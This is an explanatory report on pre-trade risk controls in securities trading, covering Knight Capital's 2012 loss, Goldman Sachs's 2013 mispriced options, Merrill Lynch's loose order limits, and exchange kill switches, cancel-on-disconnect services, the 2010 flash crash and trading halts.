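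Knight had a price collar for child orders. When SMARS received a parent order, the collar limited the price of its child orders to at most 9.5% above the best offer for a purchase, or 9.5% below the best bid for a sale. If the best offer was $10, SMARS could pay up to $10.95. The collar did not apply to any of the 212 parent orders, because it exempted orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. Even if it had applied, it would probably have done little, because a router could buy the same stock thousands of times at $10.40 without reaching the $10.95 limit.

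Before a short sale, a broker must also mark the order as short and have reasonable grounds to believe that it can borrow the shares. Knight did neither for the short sales that SMARS sent by mistake.

Knight's most relevant limit was a $2 million cap on gross positions, long and short combined, in an account it called the 33 Account. This account temporarily held several kinds of positions, including executions that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. The shares that Power Peg bought and sold by mistake fell into this category, so they began accumulating there when the market opened. The final positions were more than 3,000 times the limit.

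Exceeding the account's $2 million limit did not stop orders, because Knight had not linked the limit to order entry. It also had not linked the account to any firm-wide capital threshold, and had no such threshold that could block orders automatically. Some of its trading groups had position limits, but these did not count open orders.

Knight relied instead on a monitoring tool called PMON, which showed positions after the trades had happened. PMON sent no automatic alerts about the firm's exposure and did not display the limits, so anyone looking at the screen had to know that the 33 Account had a $2 million limit. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, and its figures were inaccurate that morning. The 33 Account mixed positions from several sources, so staff who saw the total rising could not quickly tell where the shares came from.

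### Having a limit and connecting it

Knight's $2 million limit on the 33 Account could not stop an order and did not warn anybody, so it was neither a hard block nor a soft block. Someone reading a list of Knight's limits might still have thought it cautious for a firm of that size.

A limit restrains software only if a program calculates the current exposure before each order goes out, compares it with the limit, and can refuse the order. Knight had set a limit but relied on people to enforce it. While the router made about 1,500 trades a second, someone had to watch PMON, trust its delayed figures, remember the limit, notice that the account had passed it, and persuade a colleague to shut down the router, which was also handling customers' genuine orders.

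For certain strategies in one trading group, Knight had a control that automatically stopped trading when losses passed a set amount. The SEC mentions this control in a footnote but does not explain why Knight had not built one for SMARS.

The SEC did not calculate how much difference a connection would have made. The estimates here are simple arithmetic and assume that Knight's positions grew at a constant rate. The long and short positions totaled $6.65 billion ($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion), or about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes (2,700 seconds). The loss of $460 million was about 7% of the final positions, and the last column of the table applies that percentage to smaller positions.

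| Limit, if linked to order entry | Time until it blocks new orders | Loss at 7% of the position |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | about 1 second | about $140,000 |
| $100 million | about 41 seconds | about $7 million |
| $1 billion | nearly 7 minutes | about $69 million |

Positions did not grow at an even pace, because the fault began on one server and later spread to the others. But a position limit caps how much the software can accumulate, however long that takes. If positions had grown at only a tenth of the average speed at first, they would have reached a $100 million limit in nearly seven minutes instead of 41 seconds, and the loss would still have been around $7 million.

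The 7% is a rougher assumption. Knight's own orders pushed prices against it, and smaller positions would have moved prices less, so the table probably overstates the losses. On the other hand, if the limit counted only executed trades and reports took half a second to come back, the overshoot would be about $1.2 million, which is 60% of a $2 million limit but only about 1% of a $100 million limit.

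Knight probably would not have kept a hard block at $2 million. The 33 Account held ordinary mismatches at a firm that handled a tenth of US share trading. A block that stopped the router whenever the account passed $2 million might have interrupted customers' orders on normal days, so the firm would have had good reason to raise it. The firm-wide threshold would also have had to be much higher than the limit on one account. The lower rows of the table are therefore more realistic. Even a linked limit of $1 billion, 500 times the figure Knight had chosen, would have cut the loss to about $69 million on this arithmetic. That would still have been a large loss, but Knight's revenue in the previous quarter was more than four times as much. In this case, the lack of a linked limit did far more damage than setting one too high would have done.

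Kitchen Soap regards counterfactuals as a distraction, and its objection applies to calculations like this. Saying what people should have done does not explain what they did, and hindsight makes the right choice look easier than it was. This is a good objection to the claim that somebody should have read the e-mails, but a weaker one to a linked limit, which would have worked that morning even if everyone at Knight had acted exactly as they did. Somebody would still have had to build the limit beforehand, which depended on whether the firm noticed it was missing.

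### How Knight reviewed its own controls

Knight's compliance department began assessing the firm's controls before the rule took effect in July 2011, and discussed them with business and technology staff. Together they concluded that Knight complied. The assessment consisted largely of listing existing controls and confirming that each worked as intended, which could reveal a broken control but not a missing one. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or noted that PMON could not block an order.

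When the SEC (2013) announced the settlement, Daniel Hawke, who ran its market abuse unit, said that brokers should ask of each component of each system what would happen if it malfunctioned, and what would then limit the harm. If Knight had asked this about SMARS, it would have found the gap in controls between the router and the market, even if no one had predicted the Power Peg fault.

Knight's paperwork made the gap harder to see. The firm's first narrative description of its controls, drafted in September 2011, omitted its Electronic Trading Group, a major source of its orders. A revised draft in January 2012 still left out the Lead Market Making desk, which Knight did not add until July, after the desk had been involved in erroneous trades over the previous months. Reviewers spent much of their time correcting the description before they could evaluate the controls. They also disagreed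 about whether the firm's written procedures required them to judge if a control was good enough or only to confirm that it existed. The procedure for testing whether the controls were reasonable did not cover firm-wide capital thresholds or duplicate orders.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011. It used made-up market data in a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems, and on Monday morning the Lead Market Making desk was still generating automatic quotes from that data. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It responded by restricting the quoting system to market hours, making it stop quoting after an execution, and adding a check of the test data to a checklist.

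These repairs were sensible and would have prevented a repeat of the same accident, but the SEC objected that they did nothing else. Knight did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause. Ten months later a different system failed for a different reason, and again no control stopped the erroneous orders.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certificate, which stated that Knight had "processes" in place to comply with the rule, but not that its controls complied. The SEC accepted that this was an unintentional drafting error and that he believed he was certifying compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting certificates for him, also believing that they were certifying compliance, and the report containing those certificates had a similar error.

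The SEC treated the certificate's wording as a separate violation, but the belief behind it is more worrying. If the lawyers had drafted the certificate correctly, nine senior people would have signed a false statement in good faith.

### Whether the rule failed or the firm did

Knight settled in October 2013, accepting a censure and paying a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its trading loss. It also had to hire an independent consultant, whose tasks included reviewing whether firm-wide thresholds were automatically linked to order entry before each trade. This was the SEC's first case under the rule, although WilmerHale's client note *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* points out that exchanges had already brought two smaller actions.

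The case can be read as a failure of the rule, which had been in force for a year when one of the country's largest brokers nearly destroyed itself in exactly the way the rule was supposed to prevent. Larry Tabb, who ran a market research firm, took roughly this view at a hearing seven weeks after the loss, recorded in the Senate Banking Committee's *Computerized Trading* (2012). He told senators that the rule "did not help Knight" and listed it among SEC rules that were badly specified. He said that checking orders in advance is easy on one market but very hard across 50, and that firms end up raising their credit limits to avoid dealing with them.

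The other reading is that the rule had not been properly followed. At the same hearing Chris Concannon, an executive at the trading firm Virtu Financial, reminded senators that brokers already had to set pre-trade limits for their own accounts as well as their customers'. He called these limits a firm's primary defence, and thought they would control the orders a firm sends "if everyone complied". Within days of the loss, Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, had also said that existing rules required brokers to check that their trading systems worked properly. Her statement is quoted in *SEC* (2012), a news note by the law firm CMS.

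Both had reasons to prefer this reading, since Virtu was an automated trading firm that would be subject to any new rules and the SEC was judging a rule it had written. But the facts mostly support them. The rule required a capital threshold that could block orders, which Knight did not have. It also required controls against erroneous and duplicate orders, and Knight had none at the point where orders left the firm. Tabb's complaint about dozens of markets describes a real difficulty, but it did not lead Knight to set its limit too high. Knight's limit was low, but it was not connected to any system that could block orders.

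There is some case that Knight reasonably misunderstood what the Market Access Rule required. Flanagan (2012), in *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight*, wrote that people in the industry had seen pre-trade rules as aimed primarily at hedge funds and other customers, and that Knight had drawn attention back to the brokers' own systems. WilmerHale observed that the SEC had published no formal guidance on the rule, and that some of the charges, such as those about installing and retesting code, resembled a separate regulation that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted. A careful compliance officer in 2011 could have read the rule without realising that it required a second technician to check a software update. The missing capital threshold is harder to excuse, because the rule states that requirement explicitly and applies it to the broker's own trading.

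*Systemic failures and organizational risk management in algorithmic trading* (Min and Borch, 2022) discusses Knight using "normal accident" theory, a more pessimistic view that the sociologist Charles Perrow developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them, because their parts interact in ways that nobody expects and each step follows too quickly for anyone to intervene. Knight's reused flag and misplaced counter fit his description of unexpected interactions, and its engineers' 45 minutes of searching fit his point about speed. Perrow also warned that added safety devices can make a system more complicated and people more confident.

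The theory makes a good case that some fault would eventually have got into Knight's router, but it does not show that the fault had to cost $460 million. A linked limit does not require anyone to understand the fault or intervene. Min and Borch themselves think better practices inside trading firms could help prevent collapses like Knight's.

They also warn, though, that practices that make one firm safer can sometimes make the market less stable. David Lauer, a former high-frequency trader, told the Senate hearing that during the crash of 6 May 2010 his firm and others like it withdrew their orders at once because they did not trust their data, and the market got worse. A hard block that removes a firm that handles a tenth of US share trading could have a similar effect if it trips when the whole market is under stress. On 1 August the trouble came from Knight itself, so cutting the firm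 off would have helped the market too.

On balance, the evidence favours the second reading for the limits themselves. The case provides very little evidence about whether a limit that meets the rule's requirements works, because Knight did not have one. But the rule still seems partly at fault. Knight assessed, described and certified its own controls, and did all three badly. It was in breach from July 2011 until the day of the loss, and the rule's own procedures did not reveal this. The rule did not require anyone outside the firm to test whether an order over the limit would be rejected.

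## Limits lifted or set too high at Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch

Unlike Knight, Goldman Sachs and Merrill Lynch had limits that could block an order automatically. Goldman's limits triggered blocks during a software fault in August 2013, but an employee lifted them. Merrill left its limits on, but its managers had set them so high that one mistaken order could briefly wipe out almost all of a company's share price.

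### Goldman's $1 options

Goldman traded options with its customers electronically. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, and a standard US contract covers 100 shares. One of Goldman's systems held "axes", indications of the options it was interested in trading. When a customer's order arrived, the system looked for an axe to pair with it. If it found one, it sent the pair to an exchange for execution, and if not, it sent the customer's order alone. *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*, a summary of the SEC's order on the law blog SEC Actions, explains that the price and size of an axe were contingent, and that Goldman never intended an unpaired axe to reach an exchange.

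On 19 August 2013 Goldman introduced new matching software without configuring it properly. The next morning, an order router turned thousands of axes into live orders and priced each at $1. In announcing its settlement with Goldman, the SEC (2015) said the firm sent about 16,000 of these orders to the options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

For an option worth $5 a share, an order to sell at $1 offers the buyer a discount of up to $4 a share, or $400 a contract. A price collar should catch an error of that size. Goldman checked prices, but the SEC found that its pre-market checks were unreasonably wide. Price bands like those Goldman used during the day would have stopped thousands of the orders.

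Goldman may have had a reason to allow a wider price range at that hour, because an option's last traded price dates from the previous afternoon and overnight news can make it badly out of date. But a collar that passes a $1 sale of a $5 option allows an 80% error. The SEC said "thousands" rather than all 16,000, probably because some of the options really were worth about $1, and a sensible collar would have passed those.

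### The employee who lifted the blocks

Goldman also had message throttles, which it called circuit breakers, and that morning they shut off its outgoing options orders. An employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the trading systems, then lifted several of the throttles by hand.

Nobody had told Mission Control about the previous day's software change, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015), a Bloomberg report on the settlement. The employee could see that the system was sending messages unusually fast, but he did not know about the change, which was the clearest sign of a fault.

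He thought he had the authority to lift the blocks, and nobody objected when he did, according to a Reuters report in The Star, *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). Goldman's policy apparently required authorisation from the options traders, which he had not obtained. The firm had a written policy on lifting the blocks, but the SEC found that Goldman had not distributed it properly and that the employees responsible for the blocks did not fully understand it.

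Goldman noticed the fault before the market opened. It stopped creating the orders and began to cancel those it had already sent. Yet SEC Actions reports that staff kept lifting the blocks until two minutes after the open. According to the Reuters report, the employee believed he was allowed to lift them, and his colleagues said nothing. Another possible explanation is that the throttles were also delaying the cancellations, which FIA says a throttle should never do.

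The SEC's findings mostly concern the firm's procedures, which explain the failure better than one person's carelessness does. The software let one person remove a block without the traders' approval, so the requirement to ask them worked only if he knew about it. A system that kept the block in place until a named trader approved its removal would have forced the two groups to talk and the traders to look at the orders, though they might not have recognised the fault either. ThinkAdvisor quotes an anonymous source as saying that every employee directly involved had left the firm or gone on leave by the time of the settlement.

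ESMA's rule that the trading desk must not be able to lift a hard block would not have helped, because this employee was not on the trading desk. His independence protected the firm from a trader who wanted to push an order through, but it did not give him the knowledge to tell a fault from heavy morning trading.

The SEC also criticised Goldman's written policy on software changes, which left out several precautions that would probably have prevented the incident. It criticised the firm's capital threshold too, though it said the threshold's weaknesses played no part in the events of 20 August. Goldman calculated its capital use only every 30 minutes, had no automatic way to stop orders once it passed the threshold, and for several months left a number of business units out of the calculation. The mistaken orders on 20 August traded within minutes of the open, so a half-hourly calculation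 could have come too late to stop them.

### How the exchanges reversed the trades

About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded at the start of the session. Goldman faced a potential loss of $500 million, but the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades, which reduced the loss to about $38 million. The difference of about $462 million is close to what Knight had lost a year earlier.

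The exchanges acted under their rules on clearly erroneous trades, which let them undo trades at prices far from the market. Carrier Management (2013) reported that an exchange would typically delete a price that was wildly out of range, but that the outcome was less certain for prices closer to current quotes. A $1 sale of a $5 option is easy to classify as a mistake, while a sale at $4.80 might come from a seller in a hurry. The size of Goldman's pricing error therefore made its trades easier to undo.

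The exchanges cancelled only some of the erroneous trades. The New York Stock Exchange's two options markets cancelled roughly 80% of the erroneous contracts traded there, according to an unnamed source in Better Markets' *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* (2013), which reproduces part of a Reuters report. Those markets handled only about 23% of US options trading that month, so the share cancelled on other exchanges may have been different. Each exchange had its own cancellation procedure, and Goldman and its counterparties could appeal.

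Reversing a trade also moves some of the cost to other people. Suppose a trading firm bought options from Goldman to buy 10,000 shares, and immediately sold 5,000 shares to protect itself against a fall in the price. If the exchange cancels the options the next day, the firm still owes the 5,000 shares. If the share price has risen by $2, buying them back costs $10,000 more than the firm received for them. Some firms had to wait until the next day for decisions on Goldman's trades, and one exchange warned that the cancellations might take longer to appear in the clearing house's records.

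Knight had received little of this help, and Themis Trading's *Ripple! Goldman Algo vs. Knight Algo* (2013), a post on a broker's blog, complained that Knight had been forced to keep its trades. Its author suspected favouritism, because the exchanges earned more than half their revenue from derivatives and had a reason to keep a large options trader happy, but he admitted that he might not have all the facts. The reason may instead be that Goldman's orders carried an obviously wrong price, whereas Knight made most of its trades close to the market price.

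A firm cannot rely on exchanges to reverse its mistaken trades. Under the rules, reversal depends on how far the price was from the market, and faulty software can lose large sums at ordinary prices. Reversal can also make a firm less careful, because the firm pays only part of the cost of a mistake that the exchange undoes.

### Merrill's limits

Merrill Lynch, a brokerage owned by Bank of America, had a long record of such mistakes. *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016), a joint statement by Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq, says that the firm filed more than 200 petitions over clearly erroneous trades between July 2011 and October 2014, which is more than one a week.

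On the same day as the exchanges' fine, Merrill agreed to pay the SEC $12.5 million, then the highest penalty under the Market Access Rule. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) attributes at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 to the firm's orders. Merrill neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Merrill chose four hard blocks for its orders, which checked the number of shares, the notional value, the limit price and whether the order was a duplicate, but it set some of them extremely high. In July 2011, when brokers first had to comply with the rule, most orders from its institutional share-trading business had limits of $250 million in notional value and 5 million to 25 million shares, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. Some trading desks also missed the July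 2011 deadline for a price collar.

The blocks let through several kinds of mistake. In September 2012 a customer wanted to trade 200,000 shares of Tyco over the course of a day, but a Merrill trader sent the whole order for immediate execution, and the price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013 the firm used the wrong algorithm for a customer's order to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, a cloud security company, and the price fell by more than 99% in less than two seconds. Three days earlier, a Merrill order had pushed Google's shares down nearly 3% in under a second.

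The exchanges describe the May 2013 crash in Anadarko Petroleum in the most detail. With less than a minute left in the trading day, a Merrill trader entered a market order, which accepts whatever price is available, to sell 400,000 shares for the firm's own account. He worried that part of it was stuck in the system and, without cancelling it, used an aggressive algorithm to enter a second order, for 150,000 shares. By the time both had traded, the price had fallen from $90.24 to one cent.

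A sale that size can do this if it uses up the serious offers to buy. A market order then trades with whatever remains, which may include placeholder quotes of one cent that nobody expects to use. Themis Trading thought this had happened to Anadarko. The exchanges later cancelled every trade at or below $87.56, about 3% under the price before the crash.

Fortune's *Bank of America Has to Pay $15.5 Million for Causing ‘Mini-Flash Crashes’* (2016), a Reuters report, says that Merrill's controls would have allowed an order for 10 million Anadarko shares. The 400,000-share order was about 12% of the stock's average daily volume, so that average was roughly 3.3 million shares and the size limit was about three times as large. The two orders together came to only 5.5% of the size limit. A check on the limit price would not necessarily have helped either, because a market order has no limit price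 unless the broker's system adds one.

A Bank of America spokesman told Reuters that exchanges had cancelled the erroneous trades in most instances, that the bank knew of no clients who had been harmed, and that it believed its controls complied with current rules. The cancellations probably spared many investors a loss, but they came after the crash and are a weak defence of the controls, because Merrill's own blocks should have prevented the trades.

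Merrill's periodic reviews of its controls had much the same flaw as Knight's. The reviewers confirmed that each control was in place and worked as expected, but never checked whether the thresholds were low enough to stop anything. They could have tested this by comparing the sizes of the orders behind the 200 petitions with the limits. If nearly all of those orders were below the limits, as the Tyco, Qualys and Anadarko orders were, the limits were too high.

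### Choosing the number

In one example from the SEC, Merrill set a limit of 5 million shares per order for a stock that traded around 79,000 shares a day. A single order could therefore have been about 63 times the daily volume, or three months of normal trading. If a trader who meant to sell 400 shares had typed four extra zeros, the resulting order for 4 million would still have passed.

A lower limit would catch more mistaken orders but also more legitimate ones. In an invented example, a desk sends 10,000 legitimate orders a day and one mistaken order a month. Of the legitimate orders each day, 100 are for more than 10,000 shares, ten for more than 50,000, one for more than 200,000, and none for more than 5 million. The table assumes 21 trading days a month and uses the sizes of the Tyco and Qualys orders for the mistakes.

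| Limit in shares | Legitimate orders it blocks each month | Mistaken order for 200,000 (Tyco) | Mistaken order for 381,020 (Qualys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2,100 | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| 50,000 | 210 | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| 200,000 | 21 | Lets it through | Blocks it |
| 5 million | 0 | Lets it through | Lets it through |

The limit in the top row blocks 100 good orders every day, and somebody has to check them. At three minutes each, that is five hours of work, while customers wait and prices move. After releasing 2,100 good orders in a month, an employee will reasonably expect the next one to be good too. He will probably release the mistaken order as well, so although this limit looks the safest, in practice it may protect the firm less than a limit of 50,000, which requires only half an hour of checking a day. Frequent false alarms may have had this effect at Goldman, though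 that is a guess.

The loose limit in the bottom row doesn't delay good orders, so it is easy to see why a manager would like it. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, quotes the SEC's finding that senior managers of Merrill's business units selected many of the thresholds themselves. Such managers hear from customers whenever a block delays a good order. Nobody complains about a limit that is too high until something goes wrong, and even then an exchange may cancel the trades.

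That explains Merrill's choice better than any real need for large orders does. In the table, raising the limit from 200,000 to 5 million shares lets through one more good order a day but removes the remaining protection. After the SEC began investigating, Merrill cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000, which suggests that those trading strategies had little legitimate need for larger orders. A firm choosing between 50,000 and 200,000 shares faces a real trade-off, but Merrill could have lowered its limits a long way while blocking almost no legitimate orders.

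A firm can also improve the trade-off by setting different limits for different stocks. Even a 50,000-share limit would allow an order for nearly two-thirds of a day's trading in the stock that trades 79,000 shares a day. A limit of 5% of average daily volume would be about 4,000 shares for that stock and about 167,000 for Anadarko. It would have blocked the Anadarko order for 400,000 shares but passed the one for 150,000, unless the system counted the two together.

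Volume alone is not enough to set the limit for an order like Tyco's, because the customer did want 200,000 shares and the mistake was sending them all at once. A firm could allow 200,000 shares for an order that an algorithm will spread over a day and far fewer for one that goes straight to the market. The right limits also change as trading changes, so someone has to review them. Citigroup loosened a limit in 2020 and failed to review it, and that limit contributed to its mistaken order of May 2022.

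The exchanges found Merrill's size and value limits too high to be expected to prevent erroneous orders "without additional erroneous order controls in place to supplement" them, but did not say what number would have been acceptable. By that reasoning, a broker may keep a high size limit if another control, such as a tight price collar, catches the mistakes it misses. This is sensible, but it makes any single limit harder to judge from outside, because an examiner has to know what the other controls would have stopped.

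## Exchange kill switches and market-wide trading halts

Goldman and Merrill ran their own limits, and the exchanges only cancelled trades afterwards. An exchange can also act earlier, by using a kill switch to cut off one firm whose software malfunctions or by pausing trading for everyone. US stock exchanges began to offer kill switches after Knight's loss.

### How an exchange cuts a firm off

Nasdaq's rule for its kill switch, which the SEC (2014) published for comment, leaves the most important choice, the dollar level that triggers the switch, to the trading firm. The firm sets a level for each identifier under which it trades, can change it during the day, and can leave any identifier without one. Nasdaq adds up the value of the firm's executed orders from the start of each trading day and e-mails the firm when the total passes 50, 75, 85, 90 and 95% of the level. Once the total exceeds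 the level, Nasdaq blocks new orders under that identifier, cancels the open ones, and tells the firm and Nasdaq's operations staff how many it cancelled.

In the two minutes before the opening auction and the ten minutes before the close, Nasdaq's kill switch cannot cancel orders meant for the auction, because Nasdaq forbids anyone to cancel them then. The auction may still fill those orders, and Nasdaq cancels whatever is left.

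To trade again, the firm must explain to Nasdaq why the switch tripped and why it is safe to let the firm back in. This is stricter than Goldman's arrangement, where one employee could lift a block alone, but Nasdaq's staff have to rely largely on what the firm tells them.

Suppose a firm sets its kill switch to trip at $100 million of exposure, and a faulty program trades $2.5 million a second, roughly Knight's average. The first warning e-mail goes out after 20 seconds, the last after 38, and the switch trips at 40. Nobody can do much in the two seconds after the last warning, so in a fast failure the automatic cut-off matters far more than the e-mails. The e-mails are more useful when exposure builds up over hours.

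Nasdaq calls its measure "Net Notional Risk Exposure", but the filing does not explain how purchases and sales offset each other. If the system subtracts short positions from long ones, Knight's final exposure was only $350 million ($3.5 billion less $3.15 billion). At a constant pace, it would have taken nearly 13 minutes to reach $100 million, and by then Knight would have had about $1.9 billion of long and short positions combined. If the system adds the two together, Knight's exposure would have reached $100 million in 41 seconds.

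Both figures assume that all the trading took place on Nasdaq. A firm that spreads its orders over five exchanges could trade $90 million on each without triggering a $100 million kill switch on any of them. Nasdaq said it had worked with other exchanges and FINRA to offer a standard kill switch, but that does not give anyone the firm's combined total across exchanges. The switch is also optional, whereas EU law requires trading firms to have their own kill function.

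In futures markets, a person often has to trigger the kill switch. CME Group, a large operator of futures exchanges, lists three levels at which someone can impose a block in its instructions, *Enforcing Kill Switch*: a single connection, a trading firm, or the clearing firm that guarantees the trading firm's trades. Administrators at a trading firm can block their own firm, those at a clearing firm can block any firm whose trades they guarantee, and CME's staff can block anyone. A trading firm cannot lift a block imposed by its clearing firm. If both have blocked the same connection, both must remove their blocks before it works again. The protection is weaker within a trading firm, because one administrator can remove a colleague's block, so Goldman's mistake could happen again.

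CME Group's kill switch blocks new orders in less than a second, but cancelling open orders can take longer, according to the exchange's *Kill Switch* page. The switch does not cancel mass quotes, the batches of bids and offers that market makers send in a single message. A blocked firm can send only the messages that keep its connection alive, so it may be unable to withdraw those quotes through that connection.

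Cboe, another exchange operator, lets firms on its futures exchange choose whether to cancel open orders or only block new ones. Cboe's *Kill Switch Control* explains that only the exchange's trade desk can reset the switch, but the block also ends when the system restarts for the next trading segment. If nobody has fixed the faulty program by then, it could start trading again.

### When the connection fails

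A firm that loses its connection to the exchange cannot cancel its orders in the usual way, and they stay in the market at prices that may soon be wrong. With a cancel-on-disconnect service, the exchange detects the lost connection and cancels the firm's orders. CME turns the service on by default for new connections, though the clearing firm can ask to turn it off, according to CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect*. The service does not cancel orders set to stay open until a certain date or until the customer cancels them.

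Cboe's futures exchange uses "heartbeats", routine messages that show a connection is alive, to determine when to cancel a firm's orders automatically. Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction* sets the trigger at two heartbeat intervals without any message. The shortest interval is five seconds, so orders can sit unattended for ten seconds even at the fastest setting.

FIA wants the service to be optional because cancelling orders can also add risk. If a firm has bought shares and its line drops, the service will cancel any waiting order to sell futures against them, and the firm will lose that protection. The service usually doesn't cover customers who connect through a broker's systems when their own link to the broker fails, so they have to ask the broker to cancel their orders by hand.

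CME's control room closes the connections of firms whose systems disrupt its markets and charges them $1,000 per session, up to $10,000 per event, according to CME Group's *About the Global Command Center (GCC)*. Without cancel-on-disconnect, a firm's open orders stay live after the disconnection, and someone has to cancel them with the kill switch, another CME tool or a telephone call. Cancel-on-disconnect would not have helped Knight, because its faulty router still had a working connection.

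### What a kill switch leaves behind

Because a kill switch leaves existing positions open, it can even make a careful trader's position riskier.

Suppose a trader buys $5 million of an index fund on a stock exchange and plans to offset any market loss by selling 100 futures contracts worth $50,000 each. The purchase goes through, but after the trader has sold 20 of the contracts, someone at the clearing firm suspects a fault and cuts off the trader's access to the futures exchange. The trader now has $5 million of shares and only $1 million of futures to offset them. If the market falls 3% before access returns, the trader loses $150,000 on the shares and gains $30,000 on the futures, a net loss of $120,000.

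FIA says a kill switch may let through orders that reduce risk while blocking those that increase it. That would not help here if the exchange decides which orders to allow, because it cannot see the shares. Its records show that the trader has sold 20 contracts and wants to sell 80 more, which looks like an increase in risk. The trader could sell the shares instead, unless the stock exchange has also cut off access.

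*Managing the Machine* (Rappaport, Mott and Rosen, 2016), a guide for hedge fund lawyers, reported that this was a common worry in the industry. Firms did not know how to design a switch sensitive enough to protect the market that would still let such orders through, and regulators had held back from setting standard thresholds partly for that reason.

Someone must also decide when to use the switch, or leave that decision to an automatic trigger. An automatic trigger can cut off a healthy firm on a busy day. A person at the exchange who sees an unusual burst of orders has to guess whether the firm meant to send them, as the officials who warned Knight did. FIA recommends that exchanges and brokers explain in advance when they would use a kill switch, that firms name the staff who may operate it, and that the system warn those staff of the consequences before they use it.

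### The crash of 6 May 2010

Cutting off a firm helps only if that firm is causing the trouble. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 did not require an erroneous order from any single firm. The fullest official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a joint report by CFTC and SEC staff.

At 2:32 p.m., on a day when investors were already nervous, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to protect shares it already owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. It would try to sell 900 contracts after a minute in which the market traded 10,000, and 3,600 after a minute in which it traded 40,000.

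This made the algorithm sell faster as trading volume rose. But volume also rises when fast traders pass the same contracts among themselves, so it is a poor guide to how much the market can absorb. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, one lesson regulators drew was that high volume does not make a market liquid.

In 13 minutes the algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 the market had buy orders left for fewer than 1,050 contracts, worth about $55 million, while the algorithm still had 40,000 to sell. At that moment an automatic safeguard at CME paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. After the pause, the price stabilised and began to recover.

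Many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those of 2:40. Some shares sold for less than a penny because only placeholder quotes were left, which probably also happened later in the Anadarko crash. Others sold for $100,000 each. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal again.

The fund company wanted to sell, and the algorithm followed its instructions. A size limit on child orders would probably not have blocked any of them, and there was no malfunction for a kill switch to stop. A price limit on the parent order, which the instructions lacked, might have helped. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on that day and the three days before. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as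 prices fell. But these traders and the smaller market makers never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts, 8% of what the fund company wanted to sell, so they could not have absorbed the sale for long.

CME disputed the official explanation, arguing that a sale of that size was too small or too common to cause such a crash, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader whom US authorities accused of placing large sell orders that he never intended to fill. If his orders contributed to the crash, deliberate misconduct was part of the cause. Neither the official explanation nor this one depends on faulty software, so a limit designed only to catch mistakes might have missed the problem in both cases.

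### Price bands and halts

The US already had market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all trading in shares after a large fall in an index. None tripped on 6 May, according to passages of the official report quoted in Benzinga's *SEC report lessons learned from the flash crash*. The lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, and the market began to recover before falling that far.

The CME safeguard that did work was much narrower. It paused trading for five seconds when a chain of stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level, would have moved the E-mini by more than six index points, or about 0.6%. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, and the market reopened with an auction.

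The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) also slowed trading in some shares that afternoon, with a worse result. According to CME Group's account, the NYSE put Procter & Gamble into a slow mode at 2:45:52. Orders then went to other exchanges that had not slowed trading, where there may have been fewer buyers, and the shares fell to $39.37 within 83 seconds. CME had an interest in contrasting this with its own successful pause, but when only one exchange pauses a stock, selling does move to the others.

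Regulators therefore responded first by limiting how far a single stock could move before trading paused. Two weeks after the crash, the SEC's chairman told Congress that the agency was working on this with the exchanges. In 2013 regulators began to replace the first version with price bands that apply on every exchange. For most large stocks, the band is 5% either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses everywhere for five minutes. The bands would have prevented the one-cent trades of 2010.

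The exchanges also tightened the market-wide circuit breakers in 2013. A fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 now stops all share trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% closes the market for the day.

The case for halts is that they give people time to check their data and decide whether prices make sense. The flash crash supports this for very short pauses. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the fund company's algorithm kept selling until 2:51. The price recovered while it was still selling, so buyers must have come back. This is only one case, and the price might have turned without a pause, but the timing makes that less likely.

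The argument against market-wide halts is that they can speed up the fall they are meant to stop. A trader who expects the market to close after a 7% loss has a reason to sell at 6%, before trading stops. If enough traders do this, the market reaches 7% sooner, which economists call the magnet effect. China seems to have experienced this in January 2016, when it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% move and closed the market for the day after a 7% move. When trading resumed after the first halt, the market was only two percentage points from closing for the day. It closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time within half an hour of opening, and the authorities suspended the system.

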